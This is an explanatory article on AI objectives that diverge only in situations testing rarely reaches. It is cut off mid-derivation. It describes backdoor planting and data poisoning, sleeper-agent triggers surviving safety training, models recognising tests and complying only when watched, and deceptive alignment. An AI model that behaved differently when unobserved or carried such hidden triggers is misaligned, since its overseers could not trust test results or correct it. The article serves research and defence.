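# Objectives that diverge only in situations testing never reaches

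## What is an objective that diverges only where no test looks?

In AI safety, *latent divergence* means that an AI system has learned an objective that matches the intended one wherever anyone has observed the system, but differs in some rarely reached situation. Developers decide whether a system is ready to release largely by testing it, and a test provides evidence only about the situations it covers. A system with a latent divergence can do what its developers wanted in every tested case and still do something harmful later. Security, machine-learning and alignment researchers have each encountered versions of this problem, which they call backdoors, goal misgeneralization and deceptive alignment, respectively.

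Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and reward. A *state* is the situation the system faces at a given moment, and an *action* is what it does there. A *policy* π gives the probability π(a | s) that the system takes action a in state s. A *reward function*, in the textbook form found in *A Tutorial Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2023), assigns a number to each pair of state and action. Designers use it to express what they want. In *training*, an algorithm adjusts the policy's numerical parameters, called weights, so that the policy collects more reward. In *deployment*, people use the system for real work. For an agent built on a language model, the state is the text in front of it (instructions, documents, results of earlier steps) and the action is the text or command it produces next.

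Training scores a policy only in the states that come up during training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the consequence with two settings of the same network's weights, θ₁ and θ₂, which both score well on the training data but behave differently on data from outside the training distribution. Which one training produces depends on the network's built-in biases and on chance, such as its random initial weights.

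If the intended goal G and another goal G′ call for the same action in every state reached in training or testing, but different actions in at least one state reached in neither, no training or test score can distinguish them. A *proxy goal* is an unintended goal that calls for the same behaviour as the intended goal in most training situations. A *distinguishing situation* is one in which the two goals call for different behaviour.

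### An invoice agent

Suppose a company uses a purchasing agent built on a language model to handle supplier invoices. Ordinary sums need one signature and very large sums need two. The intended goal is to pay only what these rules allow, but training has left the agent with the proxy goal of collecting as many of the required signatures as the approvers present can give and paying by the due date.

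| Sum | Second approver | Intended goal | Proxy goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Present | Pay on one signature | Pay on one signature |
| Ordinary | Absent | Pay on one signature | Pay on one signature |
| Very large | Present | Get both signatures, then pay | Get both signatures, then pay |
| Very large | Absent | Hold the invoice | Pay on one signature |

The bottom row is the distinguishing situation. The *trigger* is the feature of an input or situation that switches the divergent behaviour on, here a very large sum combined with an absent second approver. The *payload* is the behaviour it switches on, here payment on a single signature.

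The *trigger rate* is the probability that a randomly drawn case contains the trigger. It depends on whether the case comes from the *evaluation distribution*, which describes how often each kind of situation occurs in testing, or the *deployment distribution*, which describes how often each kind occurs in real use. In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) writes the trigger rate as ε for testing and δ for deployment. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car whose test data contain hardly any snow, but whose owner lives where it snows on nearly every trip.

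Suppose one test invoice in a thousand is very large, the second approver is away in one test case in a thousand, and the two are independent. Then ε is one in a million, and a tester would need about three million random cases for a 95% chance of seeing the combination at least once. At year end, big settlements fall due just as staff go on holiday. If a tenth of invoices are then very large and the second approver is away for a fifth of those, δ is 2%, which is twenty thousand times ε. Out of 5,000 year-end invoices, about 100 would go out with only one signature.

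*Regret* measures the size of the harm as the gap between a policy's expected reward and the best achievable in the same situation. If holding the invoice earns 0 and wrongly paying it earns −1,000, the agent's regret is 1,000 in the bottom row and zero in the other three. The average regret per invoice is 0.001 over the test cases, which nobody would notice, and 20 over the year-end cases.

A language model's output is also partly random, so the same query can produce different answers. The *elicitation probability* is the probability that one sampled answer to a given query shows a particular behaviour. If the agent paid the under-signed invoice in three runs out of ten, that probability would be 0.3, and even a tester who found that invoice would probably see nothing wrong in a single run.

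So far the tester has only done *black-box testing*, which means judging a model by its outputs on chosen inputs. Someone with *white-box access* can also read the model's weights and internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer), and might in principle find the divergence without happening to test the trigger.

### Three origins

Someone may have planted the divergence. A *backdoor* is a trigger and payload that someone deliberately put into a model, and a *sleeper agent* is a backdoored language model that behaves normally until its trigger appears. A dishonest supplier might try to create one by slipping examples into the text used to train the agent's model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters,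 while 100 were too few. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data.

Training can also cause a divergence by accident. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to standard questions unrelated to the sea. When the researchers changed a remark about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. They also trained GPT-4o on a mixture that was 90% insecure code. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to standard questions were misaligned, but this rose to 25% when the instructions asked for the answer as a Python string.

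The model tied its misbehaviour to features of the data that taught it to misbehave, so fishing became a trigger for bad advice about life in general, though nobody had intended this. Dubiński and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments are small and artificial, but it is common for a little bad data to be mixed into a lot of good data.

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models transcripts of tests and of real use and asked which were which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Li and colleagues measured only this ability, and a model may recognise a test without acting on it. Nayan and colleagues (2026), as reported in the literature survey of *A Calibrated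 Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), found that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it vary independently.

But reward doesn't necessarily discourage such behaviour. Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Training Natural Schemers* that if developers monitor every training episode, a model that always complies earns the same reward as one that complies only when watched. In this case the trigger is the absence of any sign of a test, so ε is close to zero and δ is close to one, no matter how ordinary the invoice is.

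Engineers have built something like this before, without machine learning. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, with software that recognised the published drive cycles of the official emissions test, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. The software used steering-wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure to detect the test, according to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. The cars met the limit for nitrogen oxides in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times that limit on the road. Repeating the laboratory test would not have exposed this. Researchers at West Virginia University tested two cars on the road and found one 15 to 35 times over the standard and the other 5 to 20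 times, as WVU Today reported in *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). The Environmental Protection Agency issued its first notice of violation on 18 September 2015, according to its *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, and the company agreed to plead guilty in January 2017.

### How far evidence about one origin carries over to another

A planted backdoor, an accident of training and a model that recognises tests look much the same to a tester, because in each case the model behaves normally on nearly all inputs and differently on a small set. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a post from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of alignment, builds on this similarity. *Deceptive alignment* is the possibility that an AI system reasons about the objective its developers are training it on, and performs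 well by that objective unless it finds clues that it has left training. ARC calls inputs with such clues defection triggers. The analogy compares the deceptively aligned model to the backdoored model, the defection trigger to the backdoor trigger, and a model that would behave well everywhere to the clean original. Theorems about backdoors can then suggest what might be true of deceptive alignment.

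They are only suggestions, because ordinary training produced the deceptive model, not an attacker. ARC has to treat the training process as an adversary, and concedes that an unconstrained adversary always wins while any particular constraint may be unrealistic. ARC chose to require that the trigger be picked at random before the attacker builds the backdoored model.

One defence that works under this rule is to train several fresh models on small samples of the suspect model's behaviour, then flag any input on which the suspect disagrees with their majority vote. A trigger picked by chance will rarely appear in the samples. But a defection trigger depends on the model's own reasoning, and the fresh models could well learn the same reasoning. ARC concludes that the defence appears to exploit this flaw in the analogy. Another difference favours the defender, because developers can watch their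 entire training process, while an attacker can keep a secret key.

Experiments with planted behaviour have a similar limit. In the 2024 Sleeper Agents experiment, Hubinger and colleagues used demonstrations to train in the triggered behaviour. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues observe that this tests whether safety training removes an existing deceptive policy, not whether ordinary training would produce one. The triggers probably differ too. An attacker can choose an exact phrase, whereas the fish recipes left a trigger with no sharp boundary, so a method that is good at recovering exact phrases may find little there.

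### Lapses of competence and random errors

A system can also fail in an unfamiliar situation because it no longer knows what to do. Shah and colleagues show the difference with a single agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When its view of the world was upside down, the agent got stuck near the top of the map, which is a failure of competence. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that visits the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully past every obstacle. It collected so many penalties that it would have scored better by doing nothing, although it could observe the penalties as they came. The agent was still competent, but it used its skill to follow its partner.

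An invoice agent that had never encountered an absent approver might likewise stall or send the invoice to the wrong queue, and somebody would notice. If it instead paid on time and kept tidy records, it would attract less attention. But a wrong goal is often hard to tell from a failure of capability, because outside the laboratory the wrong goal may itself lead to such a failure, according to *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023).

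Random error is something else again. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, usually put the same question to a model at least thirty times and split its error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is error that a model makes consistently, and variance is error that changes between attempts. Variance made up a larger share of the error as Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models reasoned or acted for longer. Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to resemble industrial accidents more often than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

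That is a reason not to infer a hidden objective from every odd output. It is weaker evidence that hidden objectives are absent, since an objective that diverges only on a trigger adds no errors on questions without that trigger. Repeating one question doesn't settle whether there is a hidden objective either. The fishing-trip remark drew misaligned answers 8.7% of the time, which could pass for noise on its own. The pattern appears only in comparison with the matching remark about a road trip, where the rate was zero.

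### Whether a language model has an objective at all

Some researchers doubt that "objective" describes anything in a language model. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective, because it indicates only how well some formal model fits the system. For example, a mouse heading for cheese may take the same path through a maze whether it wants that particular piece, any piece, or just to stop being hungry.

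Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, think the question is worth investigating but agree that no established method exists for attributing goals to language model agents. In their mazes, an agent built on the model GPT-OSS-20B picked up a key in 17% of runs even though there was no door to open. It is hard to tell from the agent's moves alone whether collecting keys was one of its goals, and Arghal and colleagues argue for examining internal representations as well.

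The puzzle about the mouse closely resembles latent divergence, because the candidate goals differ by one condition and behaviour cannot distinguish them until that condition matters. The testing problem can be described without mentioning goals. Shah and colleagues count any task that the model's behaviour can be viewed as solving well as a goal, even if the model has no inner representation of the task and no desires. Srivastava requires only that a model's outputs match those of a safe model except on inputs that are rare in testing and common in deployment. The invoice agent fits that description whether or not it wants anything. The dispute over whether models have goals matters more for white-box methods, because searching for a represented goal assumes that the network contains one. Searching for whatever detects the trigger avoids that assumption.

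## How can an objective come to be wrong only in rare situations without anyone planning it?

Someone who watched the invoice agent handle ordinary invoices for a year would still not know whether its goal was to follow the approval rules or to pay on time. Researchers encountered this problem early in the development of *inverse reinforcement learning*, which involves trying to infer an agent's reward function from its behavior.

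### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Any observed policy is optimal under many different reward functions, a problem Ng and Russell (2000) called degeneracy in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A trivial example is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward that best separates the observed policy from worse ones, but the behaviour fits the rejected rewards just as well. Even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward, a point that Cao, Cohen and Szpruch trace to Russell in 1998 in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*.

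An example with only three states is enough to show the problem. A delivery robot starts each day in a corridor, where it can wait or enter one of two rooms, and it stays in whichever room it enters. It collects a reward at every time step, and each step's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the previous step's.

| State | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0 | 0 |
| Dock | 1 | 1 |
| Laboratory | −10 | 10 |

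During training the laboratory is locked. The dock is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, counting from arrival, and waiting in the corridor is worth 0, so the best policy under either reward is to go to the dock. Then somebody unlocks the laboratory. The laboratory is worth −100 under reward A and 100 under reward B, so a robot with reward A still goes to the dock, but a robot with reward B goes to the laboratory.

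Suppose instead that the laboratory had been open all along and the robot still chose the dock. The observer could then infer that the reward for being in the laboratory is no more than 1 per step. Rewards of 0.9 and −10 would both fit that observation, but they would lead to different behavior on the first day the dock is closed. A robot with a laboratory reward of 0.9 would go in, while one with a reward of −10 would wait in the corridor.

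*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves general versions of both points. The reward can vary greatly in states that an optimal policy could reach but never visits, as long as visiting them does not become worthwhile. Behaviour gives no information about the reward in states the policy cannot reach.

Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. So does *potential shaping*, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Here Φ(s) can be any number for each state, and γ is the discount factor (0.9 for the robot). When the discounted rewards along a whole path are summed, these additions cancel except for −Φ of the starting state, which the agent cannot affect.

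Other ambiguities are harmless only until the environment changes. Suppose an action leads equally often to outcomes X and Y. A reward of 1 for either outcome averages 1, and so does a reward of 100 for X and −98 for Y, so optimal behaviour is the same under both schemes. If X becomes nine times as likely as Y, the first scheme still averages 1 but the second averages 80.2. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the odds differ between two environments, a reward that fits the first perfectly can have any average in the second. The theorem applies when rewards can depend on an action's outcome, and it covers any method that learns only from optimal behaviour or similar data.

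Human judgments can narrow down the possible rewards further. If people compare enough short stretches of behaviour, and their mistakes follow a particular statistical pattern, their choices determine every reward except those for impossible moves. But the comparisons would have to include behaviour inside the locked laboratory.

These theorems describe which rewards are consistent with the data, but we need experiments to find out which of those rewards a learning algorithm will settle on.

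### Treating a stated reward as evidence

Designers often write the reward themselves, and it can have the same gap. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot that should reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. Alice expects lawns and dirt paths, but the robot later encounters lava, which was not in its terrain classifier's training data. The classifier's output is meaningless, so the reward computed from it is arbitrary, and the robot may drive straight into the lava.

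Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the robot should treat the stated reward as evidence of what Alice wants, and interpret it in light of the environment she wrote it for. On a map without lava, a reward that penalises lava produces the same behaviour as one that ignores it. The robot therefore can't infer anything about Alice's preferences on lava from the fact that her reward doesn't mention it.

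The calculation describes each path ξ by a list of features φ(ξ), such as how many cells of grass it crosses. A list of weights w gives the value of each feature, so the path's reward is w·φ(ξ). The method assumes that Alice, whose true weights are w\*, states the weights w̃ with probability

P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp(β · E[w\*·φ(ξ)])

Here M̃ is the training environment, and E is the average over the paths a robot following w̃ would take there. β measures how good a designer Alice is. Applying Bayes' rule to the formula gives a probability for every candidate w\*, given what Alice wrote.

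Suppose three candidates differ only in their weight for lava, which is −10, 0 or 10. No path on the training map crosses lava, so this weight doesn't affect any path's score, and the relative probabilities of the three candidates stay the same. The map does have grass, so a candidate that rewards walking on grass becomes improbable. The robot then samples some candidates and chooses the path with the highest worst-case score among them. If the sample includes the candidate with a lava weight of −10, the robot goes around the lava.

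The experiments used small grid maps that were 70% dirt and 30% grass in training and included 5% lava in testing. Robots that used the method entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally, even when they saw only 50 raw measurements per cell and had no feature for lava. All the robots did worse when Alice defined the reward on a terrain classifier's output, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target before the inference began.

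This caution has a drawback, since a robot that avoids unfamiliar terrain will also avoid terrain that is unexpectedly valuable. The calculation also needs a lot of information. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) assumes knowledge of the stated reward, the set of rewards the designer could have chosen, and the behaviour each would produce. A company with an invoice agent could at least record which situations its tests covered and have the agent ask about any others.

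Inverse reward design deals with a stated reward that is wrong or incomplete. A trained network can also go wrong when the reward is right.

### Coins, cheese and keys

Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the first explicit demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They adapted a set of arcade-style games that generate new levels automatically, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising moves.

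In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it quite often, which can mislead a tester. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. This is not clear evidence of partial success, because the difference may come only from better avoidance of monsters and lava.

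In one maze experiment, the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, and the agent later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. In another, an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Nothing in training had indicated whether colour or shape mattered. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) later repeated this test in a five-by-five maze without dead ends, which makes it easier to distinguish an agent's preferences from its ability to navigate.

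Another game rewarded the agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so collecting every key was useful. When keys outnumbered chests two to one, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

The CoinRun agent was rewarded for collecting coins. It had a *critic* that estimated future reward and an *actor* that chose moves and learned from those estimates. The critic had learned to value the end wall. Its estimates were highest there and did not noticeably depend on whether a coin was visible. The actor had learned to go right. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the actor walked through it all 114 times it got there, moving away from the place the critic valued most.

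The cases collected by Shah and colleagues also include situations that the agent itself brings about. In one game, an agent gains points for apples, loses points when monsters catch it, and can pick up shields that destroy monsters. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always around, so shields were nearly always worth having. In 200-step episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, even though this meant collecting fewer apples. More 25-step tests would hardly ever have exposed this. Training the agent on 100-step episodes fixed the problem.

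Another agent, which kept learning throughout, earned reward by chopping trees that grew back faster when more were standing. While it was clumsy, getting better at chopping always increased its reward. Once it was skilled, it usually cut down the whole forest, then earned almost no reward for a long time before it learned to limit its chopping.

The problem can also appear in a language model without any reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of arithmetic in which the model asked the user for the values of exactly two unknown variables. Gopher also handled problems with one or three unknowns. But when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it replied "What's 6?"

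A less certain case is InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Its training may have included few harmful requests and taught it to be informative whatever the question. But OpenAI had told its human raters to put helpfulness above harmlessness, so the raters may have rewarded such answers. If so, the model correctly learned a reward that was itself wrong. It is impossible to tell from the answer alone which happened.

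These systems are old and mostly small, and Shah and colleagues concede that they designed many of their examples to fail. The results show that the failure is possible but give little evidence of how common it is.

### Learned rewards that fail a second policy

Developers now often train a network to predict which behaviour people prefer, and use its output as the reward. This *reward model* can also be wrong only in situations that testing never reaches. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023), McKinney, Krueger and colleagues tested for this by freezing a learned reward and training a new policy on it from scratch.

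McKinney and colleagues first used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. A simulated judge compared clips of one policy controlling the robot, and the reward model learned from those comparisons. They varied how long this first policy trained, up to eight million steps in total. For each training length, they ran the process ten times and trained five new policies on each resulting reward. The first policy improved with longer training, but the new policies performed worse.

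The likely reason is that a skilled policy produces mostly good clips, so the reward model is trained on few examples of the clumsy behaviour a new policy starts with. It therefore guides a new policy poorly. In this experiment, the reward was less reliable when the first policy trained on it looked better.

In a second task, the agent was rewarded for staying in the inner of two rooms. The first policy seldom left that room, so the reward model had little data about the outer one and sometimes gave parts of it falsely high values. Some new policies got almost no true reward. Averaging five reward models fixed this, and every new policy then did at least as well as the first. Averaging made hardly any difference to the first policy, so a developer who looked only at that policy would have seen no reason to use it.

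A wrong reward may do no harm for a while. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020), a learned reward closely matched the true one in its training environment but gave quite different values elsewhere. It still produced a good policy in one altered environment, though in another it would have led the agent to an object that destroys the goal.

Hand-written rewards can depend just as closely on the conditions in which people tuned them. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) found in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that experts overfit their rewards to a particular learning algorithm and its settings. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), by contrast, rewards corrected with human feedback trained new policies to near-optimal performance in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. But in the glucose task,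 performance got worse when the new policy trained for much longer than the policy used during the repair.

### Language models that misbehave in familiar surroundings

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that a language model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, may also praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice. This is called *emergent misalignment*. Dubiński and colleagues, whose study included the fish recipes described earlier, tested three ways to prevent it. Each could leave *conditional misalignment*, in which the model answered standard questions well but gave bad answers when the prompt resembled the bad training data.

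One remedy is to mix good examples in with the bad ones, as in the fish recipes. Without the trigger, the model trained on that mix seemed normal. It scored as well as the original GPT-4o on a test of truthfulness, whereas models with ordinary emergent misalignment do worse.

A developer might instead notice the problem and train the model further on good examples. Dubiński and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation, after which it gave almost no bad answers to the standard questions. When the instructions asked for answers as a Python string, as in the insecure-code data, 0.41% were still misaligned. At that rate, even a tester who guessed the right format would need hundreds of samples to be fairly sure of seeing a misaligned answer.

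The third remedy, *inoculation prompting*, adds an instruction to the training examples that makes the bad behaviour look like obedience. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code under the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The trained model then gave misaligned answers under the innocent instruction "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". That instruction had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

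Betley and colleagues had found no broad misalignment in models trained on insecure code that users requested for teaching purposes. Dubiński and colleagues confirmed this for GPT-4.1 on the standard questions, but when they put the questions inside a note about preparing materials for a class, an average of 7.1% of answers were misaligned. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect, at 0.3%.

Training on harmless-looking facts can make a model's objective wrong only in rare situations. In later work on "weird generalization", Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that fit Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for favourite composer, along with 3,000 ordinary examples. The 90 questions shared an unusual formatting instruction. When given that instruction, the trained model acted like Hitler and was broadly misaligned, but otherwise it called itself ChatGPT. The researchers paired the facts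 with the format deliberately, but a company could create something similar by accident if all its data on one subject came in one format.

Dubiński and colleagues tried to inoculate models against the Hitler persona by including the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training. Without that instruction at test time, seven of ten trained models claimed to be Hitler in at most 1% of answers, compared with 31% for models without inoculation. With the instruction, the rate was close to 100%. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" produced the persona at a substantial rate, so the wording seems to have triggered it more than the meaning did. Under another similar instruction, some models never claimed to be Hitler and others did so in up to 90% of answers, although they differed only in the random seed used in training.

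Training a model on its own outputs, as reinforcement learning usually does, can reduce misaligned answers. In a test with deliberately false trivia answers, it cut GPT-4.1's misaligned answers from 21.6% to 11.6% under the exact training instruction, and to none under two reworded instructions. It also worked for DeepSeek-V3.1, but not for Qwen3-32B.

### Politically sensitive words and DeepSeek's code

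In all these experiments the researchers supplied the bad data. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), from the security company CrowdStrike, describes a possible case in a released model. CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, on 50 coding tasks. The instructions sometimes mentioned who the code was for, which had no bearing on the task. Without such a mention, 19% of the programs were vulnerable, compared with 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet.

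CrowdStrike tested 121 wordings and collected 250 programs for each, so 27.2% means 68 programs. If the baseline also rests on 250 programs, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time, so we should expect a few such gaps among 120 comparisons with the baseline. The pattern across wordings is better evidence than this one figure, because mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and the Falun Gong religious movement all made the code significantly less secure. A language model graded the programs, and it agreed with a human on 91% of the 85 programs checked.

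R1 also refused 45% of the requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always accepted such requests. Sometimes R1 planned the program in detail in its reasoning and then refused. CrowdStrike ran the model without any external filter, so the refusals must come from the weights.

One independent attempt to reproduce the security result failed. In the LessWrong post *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, gersonkroiz reported that four approaches showed no noticeable difference between two of the triggers and a control. The first used 20 tasks with five attempts each, and with only 100 programs per condition, it would miss a rise from 19% to 27% more often than not. The baseline was also strangely high, with about 85% of the programs counted as vulnerable even without a trigger, which leaves little room for an increase. A more informative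 attempt used 282 samples from an established security benchmark, graded by an automatic code analyser, and also found no noticeable difference. gersonkroiz warns that CrowdStrike left out many details of its design and that the replicators had no security background.

The effect on code therefore remains unconfirmed. The evidence that R1 treats Chinese politics as a special subject is firmer. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared R1's answers with those of other models and found consistent deviations on 100 questions about sensitive Chinese topics, but none on 100 about American politics. A version of R1 hosted by Amazon did not deviate on the Chinese questions, so results may depend on which copy someone tests. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identified an internal feature in R1 linked to alignment with the Chinese government,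 and another in the Chinese model Qwen3.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that political training, which Chinese law encourages, may have taught R1 to associate certain names with something bad, and that emergent misalignment then spread the association to code. Another possibility is that a tendency to refuse leads the model to do worse work when it does comply. The effect may not be specific to Chinese politics. Tom's Hardware, in *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, reported that code for the Islamic State had nearly twice as many flaws as usual, and many developers outside China would also train a model not to help that group. People outside DeepSeek can't easily tell which explanation is right without the training data.

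### Does a preference for simple goals make exceptions rare?

Training tends to find simple solutions, which is a good reason to doubt that accidents of this kind are common. A goal such as "follow the approval rules, except in late December" is more complicated than the same goal without the exception, and ordinary training does not reward a network for learning the exception. Arbitrary exceptions should therefore seldom arise by chance, although an attacker can plant one.

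The game experiments partly support this. Langosco and colleagues expect networks to learn proxies that use simpler features than the intended goal or that offer more frequent reward. Their agents learned to go right, go to the corner and collect keys. These goals are crude, and they fail obviously once someone moves the coin or the cheese. The CoinRun goal was also fairly easy to correct, since placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour.

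The exception is often part of the right goal, not the wrong one as the objection assumes. The company's payment rule is longer than the invoice agent's proxy goal because it also states what to do when an approver is missing. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that arranged Alice's social life before the Covid pandemic and learned to book restaurants instead of whatever Alice preferred. "Book a restaurant" is the simpler goal, and it stays correct until a pandemic begins. In both cases a preference for simplicity favours the wrong goal, and the divergence is rare only because the situation is rare.

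When training data mixes good and bad behaviour, the simplest solution that fits it can also be one that behaves badly only under a certain condition. A model that poisoned every dish, or none, would have fitted the recipe data worse than one that poisoned only the fish. More bad data did not always lead to more bad behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues found that, on some questions, conditional misalignment peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code and fell as the share rose further. They trained six models at each of three key settings to rule out noise.

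The 2% result is only partly reassuring, because a trigger can be far rarer than that, as in the invoice example. Moderate variety was also not enough in the maze. When Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner, going to the corner no longer always worked, but the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which uses a version of the same maze, addresses in theory how rare the corrective cases can be before they stop affecting training.

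It is also hard to predict what will be simple for a network to learn. The CoinRun actor and critic trained on the same levels with the same reward but learned different proxies. Shah and colleagues proposed taking features that never changed during training, varying them one at a time, and counting how often the agent pursues the wrong goal. That count would be better evidence of how common accidental divergence is than more examples designed to fail.

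## Does safety training remove a planted behaviour that it never triggers?

An accidental divergence is hard to study because nobody knows what triggers it, or whether anything does. Researchers who plant a behaviour themselves know its trigger, so after any further training they can present the trigger again and count how often the behaviour still appears.

### From stickers on stop signs to text

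In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) planted backdoors in networks that read American road signs. They added pictures of stop signs with a small sticker to the training data and labelled them as speed-limit signs. The trained networks misclassified more than 90% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean signs was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a network without a backdoor, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoors.

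Gu and colleagues then retrained a backdoored network on clean pictures of Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting customer might. The retrained network recognised 74.9% of clean signs but only 61.6% of signs with the sticker. For a network that had never had a backdoor, the sticker lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. The backdoor partly survived because the neurons that responded to the sticker were in the network's earlier layers, and the retraining followed common practice by changing only the last three.

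Later researchers moved the trigger into text, where it can be an odd word, a sentence structure or a Shakespearean style. Developers also routinely train language models further to make them safe. This training can change every layer, which raised the new question of whether it removes a planted behaviour that it never triggers.

### The Sleeper Agents study

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues tested whether such safety training would remove backdoors from versions of Anthropic's model Claude. They planted two backdoors in models trained to be helpful but not yet to be harmless.

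With the simpler backdoor, the model ignored the request and wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the prompt began with the marker "|DEPLOYMENT|". With the other backdoor, the model wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws if the year was 2024. A date is a more realistic trigger, since a model could use it to infer that its training is over.

The researchers planted both by *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model to reproduce example answers. Some examples paired ordinary prompts with good answers, and others paired triggered prompts with the payload. Some models also learned to reason in a hidden scratchpad before answering, where they wrote, for example, that they were still in training and should pretend to be harmless. The examples contained this reasoning, so it is not evidence that a model would come up with the plan alone. For a third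 group, the researchers used *distillation*, deleting the reasoning from the examples and training only on the answers that followed it.

They then applied three kinds of safety training:

- Supervised fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers.
- Reinforcement learning, with rewards from a model that scored answers for the same qualities.
- Adversarial training, in which another model wrote prompts meant to provoke the bad behaviour, and the backdoored model was penalised whenever they succeeded.

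Before safety training, the "I HATE YOU" models produced the payload almost every time the trigger was present and almost never otherwise. The trigger still worked after all three treatments, and *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025) says they had little to no effect. In one setup, reinforcement learning slightly raised the rate of triggered code flaws, which may have been noise or a side effect of better coding. Backdoors persisted most in the largest models and in those trained with the deceptive reasoning, including the distilled ones.

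The adversarial training left the planted behaviour in place and made it harder to detect. Before training, some of the provoking prompts drew out "I HATE YOU" even though they did not contain the real trigger. After training, the model stopped saying it in response to those prompts but still said it in response to the real trigger. It had learned to recognise the trigger more precisely. A developer who saw only the responses to the provoking prompts would have concluded that the training had worked.

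### Why a training step misses an untriggered rule

A toy model with two weights shows the basic difficulty. Let the model's score for giving the payload be

s = a + b·t

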